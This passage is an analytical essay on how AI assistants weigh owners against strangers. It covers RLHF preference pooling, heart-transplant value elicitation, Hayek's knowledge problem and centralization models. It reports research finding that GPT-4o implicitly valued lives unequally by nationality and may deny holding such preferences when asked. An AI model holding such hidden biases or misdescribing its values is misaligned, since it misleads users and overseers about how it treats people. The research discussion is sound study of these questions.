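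The people a harmful answer would hurt are often outside the conversation, so the mix of the two kinds of data works partly as a welfare weight between the user and everybody else, although no one may have thought of it that way. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response, with a wide range indicating disagreement. When they judged responses by the low end of that range, the best version scored the harmful answer higher in only 13.4 percent of cases, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness, though someone still has to decide how cautious to be.

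### What pooling costs

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measured how much is lost by pooling everyone's choices. They described each option by a list of features and used each participant's choices to estimate how much that person cared about each feature. They summarized a model by its "impact", the change its decisions make to the average amount of each feature compared with choosing at random.

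Suppose a model that allocates kidneys favors patients who would gain 2 more years of life but have waited 1 year less. A participant who values a year of life at 3 and a year of waiting at 1 scores this model at 6 − 1 = 5. Another, who values them at 1 and 4, scores it at 2 − 4 = −2 and would prefer random choice. Because each person's score is a weighted sum of the features, finding the model with the highest total score is a standard problem in linear optimization.

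Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, if people's preferences have this form, a pooled RLHF model has the same average effects as a procedure that picks a random labeler for each question and copies that person's choice. If labelers always choose the option they value more, and each is equally likely to judge any question, the procedure is a lottery over dictators. Under those conditions labelers have no reason to lie, unlike in the Borda example, where the assistant always gives the reply with the highest score. Here the assistant gives each reply about as often as labelers choose it.

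The researchers compared this lottery with the highest achievable total on four sets of real choices. The lottery lost 15.7 percent of that total for kidney allocation, 26.0 percent for responses from language models, 31.0 percent for the distribution of donated food and 41.8 percent for trolley problems, in which a vehicle must hit one of two groups. The losses were larger where majorities were smaller. The food data came from only 19 people, while 2,387 people rated the language models' responses. "Welfare" in these experiments means how well a model's decisions match a participant's views about other people, so the effect on patients who needed a kidney could be quite different.

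On the language-model data, some participants did worse under pooled RLHF than under random choice, as did some when the model maximized total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone, and proved that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. The minimum protected those people but lowered average welfare, mostly because satisfying a small number of people's preferences meant giving up a lot of welfare for others. The researchers acknowledge that such tools give power to whoever sets the weights and minimums. They add that RLHF already sets labelers' weights through the choice of who enters the pool.

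Even the total in these experiments depends on a common unit. The statistical model assigns larger numbers to a participant who chooses consistently than to one who wavers, so the consistent participant counts for more unless somebody rescales the numbers.

### Averaging values for heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) made the weights explicit in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They recruited 26 people through academic communities and showed them pairs of possible results for the American heart-transplant system. For example, one result might have more deaths on the waiting list and the other fewer transplants. After about 40 comparisons per person, they could estimate how much each respondent cared about six goals.

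The average weight was 0.37 for years of life gained per donated heart, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and 0.12 for the share of patients who get a transplant within a year. Transplant rates for patients who are hard to match biologically had an average weight of 0.10, those for patients from poor communities 0.09, and short transport distances 0.04. Respondents disagreed considerably. The standard deviation for waiting-list survival was 0.20, more than two-thirds of its average weight.

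The researchers then trained an allocation policy on these averages and tested it in a simulation with patient records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95 percent of the score that a planner with perfect foresight would have, compared with 66 percent for the existing American policy and 92 percent for a simple rule of giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most years. These percentages measure how well each policy serves the average values of 26 people, and a different group might have produced a different target.

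Zilberstein and colleagues also had to normalize each person's weights before averaging them. They scaled the weights so that their squares added up to 1, and noted that they could have made the weights themselves add up to 1 instead. Suppose one respondent cares only about years of life and another cares equally about years of life and waiting-list survival. If each person's weights add up to 1, years of life gets 75 percent of the combined weight. If the squares add up to 1, it gets about 71 percent, because that rule gives more influence to people with balanced views.

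This is a small difference, and anybody can see where it comes from. A patient who thinks 0.10 is too little for hard-to-match people can object to that number, whereas a user of an ordinary assistant has no such number.

### Exchange rates between lives

Researchers can try to infer a finished model's weights from its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders, required an answer of "A" or "B", and estimated how often the model preferred one outcome to the other.

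They then fitted an average utility and a spread to each outcome so that these numbers predicted the choices. The fit was better for larger models. The largest models had circular preferences (X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X) in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U = a ln N + b

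If two countries have the same a, setting their utilities equal gives an exchange rate of e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. When that difference is 2.3a, ten lives in one country are worth one in the other. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, valued about ten American lives the same as one Japanese life. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

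They suspect that these values come mainly from the text the models learned from, because models from different companies had similar values and grew more alike as they got larger. If so, the ratio could have emerged from text that people wrote for other purposes, without anyone at OpenAI deciding what an American life was worth.

Critics have questioned whether the models hold these values at all. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the same countries using rating scales. The scores were fairly uniform on a five-point scale, where the midpoint meant valuing the lives equally, but a hierarchy of countries appeared on a four-point scale with no midpoint. The original method may therefore have turned a slight preference into a firm ranking.

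That weakens the ten-to-one figure, but it doesn't show that the leaning is harmless. An assistant with one appointment to offer and two people who want it can't just answer "equal". It could toss a coin, but if it simply picks, a faint leaning could decide who gets the appointment every time. A neutral option might also show what the model learned to say about equality and hide how it chooses when it has to.

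Whether the rates are stable depends on what changes. Mazeika and colleagues found that their results held when they translated the questions, rephrased them, relabelled the options or put unrelated text before the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues changed the task. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choices between 50 outcomes, either as bare questions or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason for a few hundred words before choosing.

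The broad order of different kinds of outcome stayed much the same, but the exchange rates shifted between tasks by a median factor of 2.47, enough to turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or 25 to one. The rates move so easily partly because, under the formula, a change of only 0.9a in the difference between two fitted utilities multiplies a rate by 2.47.

In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked the models to compare 15 countries on traits such as beauty, culture and democracy. They tested every pair of tasks for each model and trait, and found a statistically significant difference in 37 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models to the choice of task. The bare question tended to favor richer countries more than the other tasks did, rather than giving an average of their results, so an audit that used only bare questions would have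 missed much of the variation.

A model therefore has a range of weights for a Japanese or an American life rather than a single one, and the task influences which of them it uses. An assistant might treat Ana's neighbors differently when it books an appointment than when it drafts an email about one. There is also little evidence on how well these survey answers predict what an assistant does when it acts. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time in open-ended questions, but one of those questions was a hypothetical about which painting to save from a fire.

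### What developers write down

Developers also write rules for their models, and these can override some of what the models learn in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says in its preamble that the company wants models that meet the needs of users and developers, while it works to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity. One of its three stated goals, to prevent models from "causing serious harm to users or others", includes people outside the conversation.

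OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, which it doesn't want models to pursue on their own initiative. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The Spec's preamble sets out the aims behind the more detailed rules and isn't a direct instruction to the model.

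On these principles, OpenAI is not trying to build an impartial assistant. A ban on serious harm works more like a threshold than a weighted sum. If waiting a few more weeks for a doctor counts as serious harm, the assistant should not hoard the slots, however convenient that would be for Ana. If it doesn't, the ban does not protect the strangers, and the outcome depends on the other rules and on what Ana asks for. OpenAI must decide where serious harm begins, and that decision affects strangers as much as a welfare weight would. The company admits that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

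Anthropic trains Claude with a written constitution. Halpern and colleagues argue that such documents do not avoid the problem of combining people's views, because a constitution is itself made by combining views about principles, and somebody has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

An assistant that serves only its owner would inherit weights too. Suppose Ana's assistant is holding two doctor's appointments that suit her equally well and has to give one back. Giving back the first would let a retired teacher see a doctor this week, and giving back the second would do the same for a student. A weight of 1 for Ana and 0 for everybody else doesn't determine which appointment to release. If the assistant leans toward the teacher or the student, that leaning will come from its training text, its labelers or its developer's rules, none of which Ana chose.

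## Hayek's case against central planning and how far it reaches an assistant

Critics who say that nobody knows enough to set or apply welfare weights are borrowing from Hayek, who made two arguments against central planning that are easy to confuse. His argument about values is that nobody has a ranking of everyone's needs complete enough to plan by. His argument about facts is that knowledge of what people need, and of what could meet those needs, is scattered among millions of people. Solving one problem would not solve the other, since a machine that could read every mind would still lack an agreed ranking, and planners in a society with perfect moral agreement still wouldn't know which factory had an idle lathe this morning.

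### The missing ranking

Planners describe their goal with phrases such as "the common good" and "the general welfare". Hayek, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), objected that these phrases are too vague to determine what anybody should do. A government that directs all of a country's resources has to decide whether the next ton of steel goes into hospital beds, tractors or pianos. It needs a scale that ranks every need of every person to make such decisions. Hayek called this a "complete ethical code" and argued that no society has one.

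Free societies have had no reason to develop a shared ranking of people's aims, because people who run their own lives seldom have to agree on whether one stranger's piano lessons matter more than another's new roof. Hayek thought that moral rules had become fewer and more general as civilization grew, until they mostly set limits within which people could do as they liked. A planner who looked to those rules for a ranking would find that they leave most such choices open.

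Voting doesn't fill the gaps. Hayek pointed out that every member of a parliament might prefer some plan to no plan, even though no particular plan has a majority. He compared a public that agrees on planning, but not on the plan's purpose, to a group that commits to travelling together before choosing a destination and may end up on a journey most of them don't want. Parliament then hands the choice to experts, who have to use their own scale of preferences. A public that demands AI "for the benefit of everyone" could be in the same position if it hasn't agreed on how to weigh competing aims.

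Hayek added a point about the limits of the mind that brings this argument close to his later one. Nobody can take in more than a tiny fraction of other people's needs, so only partial scales of value exist, each in one person's mind. This is as true of altruists as of egoists, because even someone who cares warmly about everyone she knows cares about very few of the people alive. Hayek denied that individualism assumes people are or should be selfish. He concluded that people should be free, within limits, to follow their own values instead of somebody else's.

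That conclusion doesn't favor owner-weighted assistants as such. If Ana wants her assistant to give strangers equal weight, an assistant that does so is following her values. Hayek's argument counts against an impartial assistant when a developer's weights replace hers. It would apply equally to a company that sold generous people an assistant that considered only its owner's interests.

### Knowledge of time and place

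A year later, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) began by supposing that the ranking was available. He wrote that if we had everyone's preferences and every relevant fact, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic, but no single mind ever has all the facts.

Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with more everyday knowledge. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. An estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone in a week, and a foreman knows that one of his machines is standing idle. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and it is lost in statistics because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

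The man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's answer to this problem was the price system, which he explained with the example of tin. Suppose that somewhere in the world a new use for tin appears, or a source of tin disappears. The few people who know about it start competing for the remaining supply, and the price rises. Manufacturers elsewhere see that tin has become more expensive, so they use less of it or switch to other materials. The prices of those materials then rise, and their users look for substitutes too. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, though hardly any of them know whether new demand or lost supply made it scarce. Hayek called this a marvel, but he also said that the adjustments are never perfect and that they work less well when prices are rigid.

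Ludwig von Mises started the socialist calculation debate in 1920. If the state owned all the mines and factories, he argued, nobody would trade them, so they would have no market prices, and planners couldn't tell whether one way of making a thing was more wasteful than another. Hayek contributed two essays to a 1935 collection on the debate, *Collectivist Economic Planning*. The socialist economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them when there were shortages and lowering them when there were surpluses. So by 1945 some prominent socialists accepted that an economy needs prices of some kind, and Hayek was mostly arguing with economists who wrote as if the planner already had the facts.

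Mises's argument barely touches an impartial assistant, which works in an economy where people still own and trade things. Hayek's points about scattered knowledge are harder to dismiss, and he later extended them. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture that appeared in English in 2002, he argued that competition between businesses, like a race, is worth having only because nobody knows the result in advance. It reveals which goods are scarce and even which things are goods. People couldn't report all their skills to a government agency, because much of what they have is *tacit knowledge*, which they use but can't fully put into words, such as a knack for spotting an opportunity once prices have shown them where to look.

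Hayek described competition as "discovering" facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. In *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, Witt (2013) attributes to him the stronger claim that competition also creates new knowledge through innovation. Suppose nobody in Ana's city has ever opened a skin clinic in the evening. Even the patients may not know whether they would use one until somebody opens one. An AI system of the kind some people now hope to build, which would gather every fact anyone knew, would not find this one.

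Hayek admitted he couldn't test his claim about competition directly. In an experiment where the observer knows all the facts beforehand, competition can't reveal anything useful, and outside such experiments nobody can count the facts it failed to reveal. Instead, he compared whole societies, and thought history showed emphatically that those using competition did better.

### A small decision beside other people's

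An assistant usually adds one small decision to those other people make, whereas a central planner replaces their decisions. When Ana's assistant books a dermatologist, the clinics still set their hours, the doctors still decide whom to treat first, and the other patients still make their own bookings. To choose between taking one slot and taking five, the assistant has to compare those two options, but it doesn't have to rank Ana's appointment against unrelated needs across the economy. A rough range of weights may be enough for that comparison, as Sen's work on partial comparability suggests. A general moral rule of the sort Hayek thought people did share, such as not taking what you won't use, may also be enough.

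An assistant can also read prices. Suppose Ana needs solder, which contains tin. Her assistant doesn't have to work out how badly a cannery on another continent needs the metal, because the cannery's demand has already affected the price, and Ana gives up something else by paying it. For purchases like this, an impartial assistant could shop much as an owner-weighted one would. The match isn't exact, because prices depend on people's *willingness to pay*, the most money they would give up for something, and a rich buyer can outbid a poor one who needs it more. Hayek accepted that markets don't in general satisfy the more important needs first. Prices can also leave out harms to third parties, such as pollution from the smelter.

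The appointments are harder because Ana pays nothing to hold the five slots, each of which could save somebody else weeks of waiting. The assistant has Ana's diary but no information about the patients who are waiting. A fee for late cancellation would give it some of that information. Without one, it has to judge those patients' interests itself, so Hayek's argument about local knowledge has some force here.

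Hayek's argument is much stronger against an assistant that sacrifices its owner's interests for someone else's than against one that only avoids taking more than its owner will use. To stop at one slot, the assistant needs only the facts that appointments are scarce, that people are waiting, and that Ana will keep just one. An engineer in another country could know these general facts. To give up Ana's only slot because the next patient has a more dangerous mole, the assistant would need information about that patient.

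### When an assistant does resemble a planner

Some AI systems do allocate things for everyone at once. The heart-transplant policy that Zilberstein and colleagues trained has to compare each patient with all the others, and it can't use prices, because American law forbids the sale of organs. It needs a ranking of needs, as Hayek said a planner would, but only for one kind of need, and the researchers managed with six goals. A single superintelligence that ran an economy would need a ranking that also covered housing, schools, music and everything else, and it would immediately run into the gaps in people's shared morality.

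Many small assistants could together have the same effect. Hayek saw something similar in the growth of government, arguing that once the state controls a large enough share of a country's resources, its choices shape what happens to the rest. By an official estimate, German authorities directly controlled 53 percent of national income in 1928, and Hayek thought this gave them indirect control of almost all economic life. That is a bold inference from one figure, and he didn't say where the threshold lies. But the mechanism is plausible for assistants. If millions of copies with the same weights made most of a country's medical bookings, clinics would arrange their hours around them, and patients who still booked by telephone would have to fit those hours too.

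A rule that works well for one assistant can also fail when they all follow it. Suppose a thousand people have mild complaints, and each person's assistant leaves tomorrow's first appointment for somebody who needs it more. If only one assistant did this, another patient would probably take the appointment. But if they all do it and no urgent patient appears, the doctor sits idle for half an hour while a thousand people wait.

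Identical assistants would try fewer things, too. If they all judged an evening clinic to be a poor use of doctors' time and sent everyone elsewhere, it would close before anybody learned whether patients liked it. Some of this danger comes from copying rather than impartiality, since millions of owner-weighted assistants built on one model could make the same judgment. But those assistants would still have different aims because their owners want different things, while impartial copies would share their aims as well as their mistakes.

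### Criterion and decision procedure

Defenders of impartial assistants have a good reply to the argument about scattered facts. An agent that knows little about strangers should often leave them alone, but this is advice about how to act and doesn't make their welfare less important. Philosophers distinguish a *criterion*, the standard that makes an action right, from a *decision procedure*, the method an agent uses to choose its actions. A doctor's criterion may be the patient's health, while her procedure is to follow a checklist without thinking about health.

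Railton (1984) developed this distinction in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality* for consequentialism, the family of views on which an act is right if it has the best consequences. A subjective consequentialist tries to work out which available act would do the most good and then does it. An objective consequentialist judges acts by the same standard but may choose them another way.

Railton gave several reasons why calculating can lead to worse results. There may be no time for it in an emergency. Some choices, such as which shoelace to tie first, aren't worth the effort, and anyone who tries to calculate how long to spend calculating faces an endless regress. A timid employee who stops to consider whether to ask for a raise will lose his nerve. Railton also imagined a demon who punishes humanity whenever people fail to follow Kant's ethics. Consequentialists in that world would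 have every reason, by their own criterion, to give up their old habits of thought and become Kantians. Which procedure works best is an empirical question, he wrote, though not an easy one.

Hayek's account of markets fits this scheme surprisingly well. In his 1968 lecture, he proposed judging an economic order by how well it allows a randomly selected person to pursue their goals, when nobody can predict who will benefit. That is close to Harsanyi's idea of choosing as if you had an equal chance of being anyone. Hayek would have refused to add up the results as Harsanyi did. Still, he recommended competition to everybody because he thought it improves the prospects of a person picked at random, and someone could share that aim and reject central planning as a bad way to achieve it.

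Railton's criterion depends on what actually happens, which an agent often can't know. Under the criterion in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991), an agent should instead choose the act with the highest expected value, given the probabilities as it sees them. This can mean choosing an act that the agent knows is not the best. In an example from *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), rescuers don't know which of two flooding mine shafts holds the trapped miners. They should take the option that saves most of the miners whichever shaft they are in, rather than gamble on saving all of them.

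Jackson used the same reasoning to explain why a person who values everyone equally may still spend most of their effort on friends and family. We are better at predicting how our actions will affect people we know.

### An hour's help

Suppose an assistant has an hour to spare. It knows what its owner needs, and an hour of help is worth 8 to her. A stranger needs help with one of four equally likely tasks, and the assistant can't tell which. The hour is worth 12 to the stranger if the assistant picks the right task and nothing otherwise, so guessing has an expected value of 12 ÷ 4 = 3. An impartial assistant therefore helps its owner, even though it gives her no extra weight and the stranger could gain more.

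Suppose the assistant can ask the stranger which task it is, and asking reduces the stranger's benefit by 1. Asking and then helping is worth 12 − 1 = 11, which is enough to make an impartial assistant switch, but not one that gives its owner double weight.

| Choice | Owner's weight is 1 | Owner's weight is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Help the owner | 8 | 16 |
| Guess the stranger's task | 3 | 3 |
| Ask, then help the stranger | 11 | 11 |

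Before these two assistants could ask, they behaved the same way, though one helped its owner because it knew what she needed and the other would have helped her anyway. Any weight on the owner above 11/8 (about 1.4) prevents the switch.

Railton and Jackson would judge the original choice differently. If the stranger in fact needed the third task, helping with it was the assistant's best choice. Helping the owner was therefore wrong by Railton's criterion, even though a sensible procedure led to it. It was right by Jackson's criterion because the assistant used the information it had.

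On either view, ignorance justifies favoring the owner only while it lasts. In *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (2009), the philosopher Michael Smith imagines a man named Bloggs who can give $100 to his child or to a stranger. Bloggs knows that the stranger would benefit slightly more and that nothing else differs, but he gives the money to his child. A better understanding of his child's needs can't be what justifies his choice.

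Institutions can also remove the excuse of ignorance. Mulgan (1994) notes in *The Demands of Consequentialism* that consequentialists have often defended spending money close to home because we know little about distant people, an argument that Mill and Sidgwick discussed before Jackson defended it. Mulgan replies that good aid agencies now do more with a donation than well-off people could by spending it among themselves. The donor doesn't have to know which village needs a well, because somebody at the agency does. An assistant that could send a question to a stranger's assistant would be in much the same position as the donor.

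Some simplifications in the hour-of-help example favor the impartial assistant. The example assumes that the stranger's answer is always right. If the stranger names the right task with probability p, asking and then helping is worth 12p − 1, which is more than 8 only when p is above three-quarters. People who want help may also exaggerate how much they need it.

The example also supplies a list of tasks with their odds and payoffs. The philosopher Fred Feldman argues that utilitarians can't escape the charge of impracticality by moving to expected utility. Hayek made a similar complaint about economists who took all the data as given. A real assistant might not realize there was a fifth task. It could use an estimate of how reliable its guesses about strangers usually are, but it would still have to get that estimate from somewhere.

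More accurate guesses can still raise a moral problem. *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (Heydari Fard, 2018) describes a woman whose watch disappears from her office. She suspects the one Black person in a room of six strangers because of national crime statistics. Heydari Fard argues that her inference could count as rational on Jackson's account and still be blameworthy. An assistant that improved its odds from one in four by guessing a stranger's needs from race or religion would be open to the same criticism. Asking the person would usually be fairer and more accurate.

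None of this supplies the ranking that Hayek found missing in 1944. The figures of 8 and 12 already put the owner and the stranger on a common scale, and somebody had to choose that scale. Separating the criterion from the decision procedure answers the argument about scattered facts, because local decisions can be best by an impartial criterion, but the criterion still needs weights.

### Special duties as a division of labor

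The political philosopher Robert Goodin offers another way to combine equal concern with special attention to some people. In *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?* (1988), he asked why people think they owe more to their compatriots than to foreigners. He found that the obvious answer, that a special relationship makes ordinary duties stronger, fits only half of the facts. Governments do give citizens more help, but they may also conscript them, commandeer their trucks and pollute their air in ways that would wrong foreigners abroad. If citizenship strengthened every duty, the duty not to harm citizens should be stronger too.

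Goodin also rejected the idea that a country is a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. Foreign workers who contribute for years often get less than full membership. Citizens with severe disabilities remain members even if they will always receive more than they contribute, and most people would be appalled at the idea of expelling them.

He himself proposed that special duties are a way of assigning general duties to particular agents. Lifeguards on a crowded beach, for example, each watch one stretch of water, although no swimmer's life matters more than another's. If they all watched every swimmer, they would get in each other's way and miss people. Assistants could divide their work similarly, with each looking after the person whose diary, tastes and worries it knows best. Each would put its owner first without giving the owner's welfare a weight above 1.

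This gives an impartial designer a good reason to build something that looks like a loyal assistant, but the loyalty is conditional. On Goodin's account, special duties get all their moral force from general duties, so general considerations can override them. A lifeguard should cross into the next stretch of beach if a swimmer is drowning there and the other lifeguard has fainted. The arrangement also works only if someone is watching each stretch. People with no assistant, or a bad one, are like swimmers on an unguarded stretch, and an impartial designer would have to provide for them in some other way. A designer who simply gave owners double weight would have much less reason to do so.

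Railton made a related point about disasters. In a country with no organized relief, people everywhere might have to drop what they were doing and help. Where a good public system exists, the same people would probably be uncoordinated and ill-informed, and get in the way of skilled workers. He expected consequentialists to do more good by supporting better institutions than by "free-lance good-doing". Critics of impartial assistants can use this argument, since an assistant that leaves its owner to help a stranger is freelancing. The argument is weaker where those institutions are missing or where, as at the clinics, the rules leave a gap that assistants can exploit.

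### The license to override

If loyalty is only a means, someone has to notice when it stops serving its purpose. This was easy in the hour-of-help example, but critics reply that an assistant allowed to put strangers ahead of its owner will often misjudge when to do so, and that its mistakes could outweigh the benefits of its good decisions.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an assistant has 100 separate hours to allocate, each worth 8 to its owner. A stranger would gain 11 from 10 of those hours, but only 3 from each of the other 90. The assistant correctly gives away 9 of the 10 hours that are worth more to a stranger, but it also mistakenly gives away 18 of the other 90, or 20 percent. The 9 correct decisions gain 3 each, or 27 in total, while the 18 mistakes lose 5 each, or 90 in total. The combined result for everyone is 63 worse than if the assistant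 had never considered strangers. To break even, it would have to cut its rate of false alarms from 20 percent to 6 percent.

An impartial designer has to take this seriously, because the loss is a loss by the impartial standard. Railton accepted a similar conclusion about people. In his example, Juan travels to see his wife, Linda, when she is feeling low, though he knows the fare would do more good if he gave it to a charity for a well. Juan acts wrongly by Railton's criterion. But a man who could coolly stay home and write the check might be less devoted to Linda, more cynical and self-centered, and do less good over his life. So it may be better for Juan to have a character that sometimes leads him to knowingly act wrongly. By the same reasoning, the best assistant might be one that keeps working for its owner even when it can see a better use for its time.

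The comparison is limited because Juan can't choose his character one decision at a time, while engineers may have more freedom with software. An assistant could give up an hour for a stranger without having to become cold towards its owner afterwards.

The assistant's owner might become colder towards it, though. Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that Railton misidentified the problem. A consequentialist friend may be full of affection, but he is still disposed to end the friendship if it stops being for the best, and they think this disposition spoils it. People rarely want friendship from a booking program, but they do want to rely on it. If Ana knows that her assistant may give her appointment away, she has a reason not to mention that her mole is probably harmless. The assistant would then know less about her, and its knowledge of her was the main reason for letting it put her first.

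A designer could respond by narrowing the license to emergencies. Suppose the stranger would gain 100 instead of 11 in each of the 10 real opportunities. With the same error rates, the 9 correct decisions now gain 92 each, or 828 in total, and the 18 mistakes still lose only 90 in total. An assistant that judges strangers' needs rather badly can therefore do a lot of good by interrupting its owner's errands for emergencies, but it does harm by interrupting them for small improvements. People expect roughly the same of a decent human assistant, who would stop for an emergency but otherwise finish the errand.

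Even a narrow license to help strangers in emergencies is riskier for an assistant than for a human secretary, because many copies of the assistant can make the same mistake at once. When a secretary wrongly decides that a stranger's problem is an emergency, one employer loses an hour. If a million copies of an assistant responded to the same false alarm, the stranger would get a million offers of help and a million owners would each lose an hour.

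## Whether capable AI removes the knowledge problem

Hayek made his case before any planner had a useful computer. Whether AI defeats it depends on which obstacles the planner faces. The calculation might be too hard, or the facts might not reach whoever is doing it. The people who know the facts might be unable to put them into words, and some facts might not exist until somebody tries something new. AI helps with all of these, though not equally. People may also lie, a problem Hayek mostly left aside.

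### Doing the calculation

In 1967 Oskar Lange, Hayek's socialist opponent, suggested putting the economy's equations on a computer, which would solve them in less than a second. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek accepted that computers could easily handle the formulas once somebody had all the facts. *Dealing with the Complexity of Economic Calculations* (Rust, 1997) quotes both remarks.

Both men may have underestimated the computation required. The blog essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) considered linear programming, which finds the quantities that give the highest weighted total of output from limited resources. With the best methods of the time, a problem with a thousand times as many quantities could take about 30 billion times as long to solve. The Soviet Union had some 12 million distinct products in 1983, and a fast computer might calculate a plan for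 them in a second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to count the same product separately in each location. With a thousand locations, a single plan would take roughly a thousand years. Settling for a nearly optimal plan would save very little time, according to the essay.

That last point is now out of date. *PDLP* (2025) describes a solver that handles problems with up to 6.3 billion nonzero coefficients by accepting answers that are only approximately optimal but obey the resource limits almost exactly. Without the technique for finding such answers, the solver could solve only two of the eleven test problems. *D-PDLP* (2026) extends this kind of solver to many graphics processors at once. The Soviet problem would still be larger, and it also includes fixed costs. For example, a flight to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much half empty as full. Fixed costs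 take the problem outside linear programming, into a class with no efficient general method.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a broader argument based on how difficult the computation would be. A system that optimized everyone's preferences would have to plan under uncertainty. For some versions of that task, computing time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and for others no program can solve every case. The paper still allows that such a system may not be "a practical impossibility", and concludes only that it would probably be much less efficient than more pluralistic arrangements.

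The hardness results don't seem to rule out approximate solutions, because they concern optimal plans and worst cases. Rust, whose work the paper cites on the efficiency of decentralized decisions, argues that whether a given machine can find a good enough answer in time is an empirical question. He accepts that even approximation can be intractable in the worst case, but real problems often have a structure that makes them easier. He also conjectures that decentralization has a computing advantage, and describes an exception. Two people who must act on private signals without talking face a notoriously hard problem, which becomes easy once they can tell a central planner what they know.

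Markets must also rely on approximations. *Can Markets Compute Equilibria?* asks how markets could find equilibrium prices if computers can't. In *The Complexity of Exchange*, Axtell (2005) models people trading in small groups at varying prices. They always reach a stable result, but it isn't the textbook equilibrium, and the trading shifts wealth between them. A planner who falls short of the optimum may still do no worse than a market.

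Computing power hardly matters for Ana's assistant, since comparing five slots with one takes almost no time. Even for a whole economy, making the calculation easy does not answer Hayek's question. In the simulations in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, a planner had an average loss of about 0.10, against 0.27 for the better of two market systems. But the planner could use a table of what every industry needed from every other that the market's firms couldn't use. In one typical simulated economy, 41 percent of industries had no firm. The paper acknowledges that these choices favor the planner.

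### Moving knowledge to headquarters

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI can give the center much of the knowledge it lacks. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. The managers can't work together without headquarters. The three parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the income using the Shapley value, which pays each party the amount it adds by joining, averaged over every order in which the three could join.

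Headquarters and the two managers can join in six orders. In two of them, a given manager joins last, and her effort adds the same amount whoever owns the cafés. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining three, she joins before headquarters, so she has only what she owns. If she owns her café, she has something to work with in those three orders, which gives her more reason to put in effort.

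The model needs two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters has both cafés to direct instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the one-café yield that she could get without headquarters, and runs from 0 to 1. If that one-café yield is 1, and we leave out the part that ownership doesn't affect, her incentive to make the effort is:

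Headquarters owns both cafés: λ/6

Each manager owns her café: 1/6 + α/2

Central ownership gives the manager the stronger incentive when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. It also strengthens headquarters' incentives, so it produces more in total under this condition (Proposition 1). Joint direction has to raise the yield by more than 60 percent if a manager could get a fifth of the yield alone, and by more than 150 percent if she could get half. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership can also produce more below the threshold if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

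Proposition 2 restates Hayek's argument. It assumes that a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge, which she cannot hand over. Owning the other café then adds nothing when headquarters works with only one manager. Central ownership gives headquarters no extra incentive and removes the managers' fallback, so local ownership produces more. AI could reverse this by turning what managers know into sales records, transcripts and trained models that headquarters can own, in which case Proposition 1 applies again.

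Headquarters also has to be able to use the knowledge. In an extended model with N similar cafés, of which it can coordinate only K, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 2.5 if headquarters can coordinate five of them and about 1.2 if it can coordinate all ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, the number headquarters can coordinate, because AI can read far more at once than any manager.

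Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to tell its stores when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and its central managers chose what each one stocked. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. This evidence fits their model, but it mostly predates capable AI, and mergers or cheaper supplies could also explain why big retailers grew. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that the trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

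Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that favor local decisions. People may remain better at reading a face or handling a rare case, and unusual preferences are hard to predict. A rover on Mars has to make some decisions itself, because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Contracts between machines can't cover every contingency. Laws may require local or human control, and people may simply want a human judge. They expect the technical obstacles to matter less as AI improves, though a society could keep the legal ones indefinitely.

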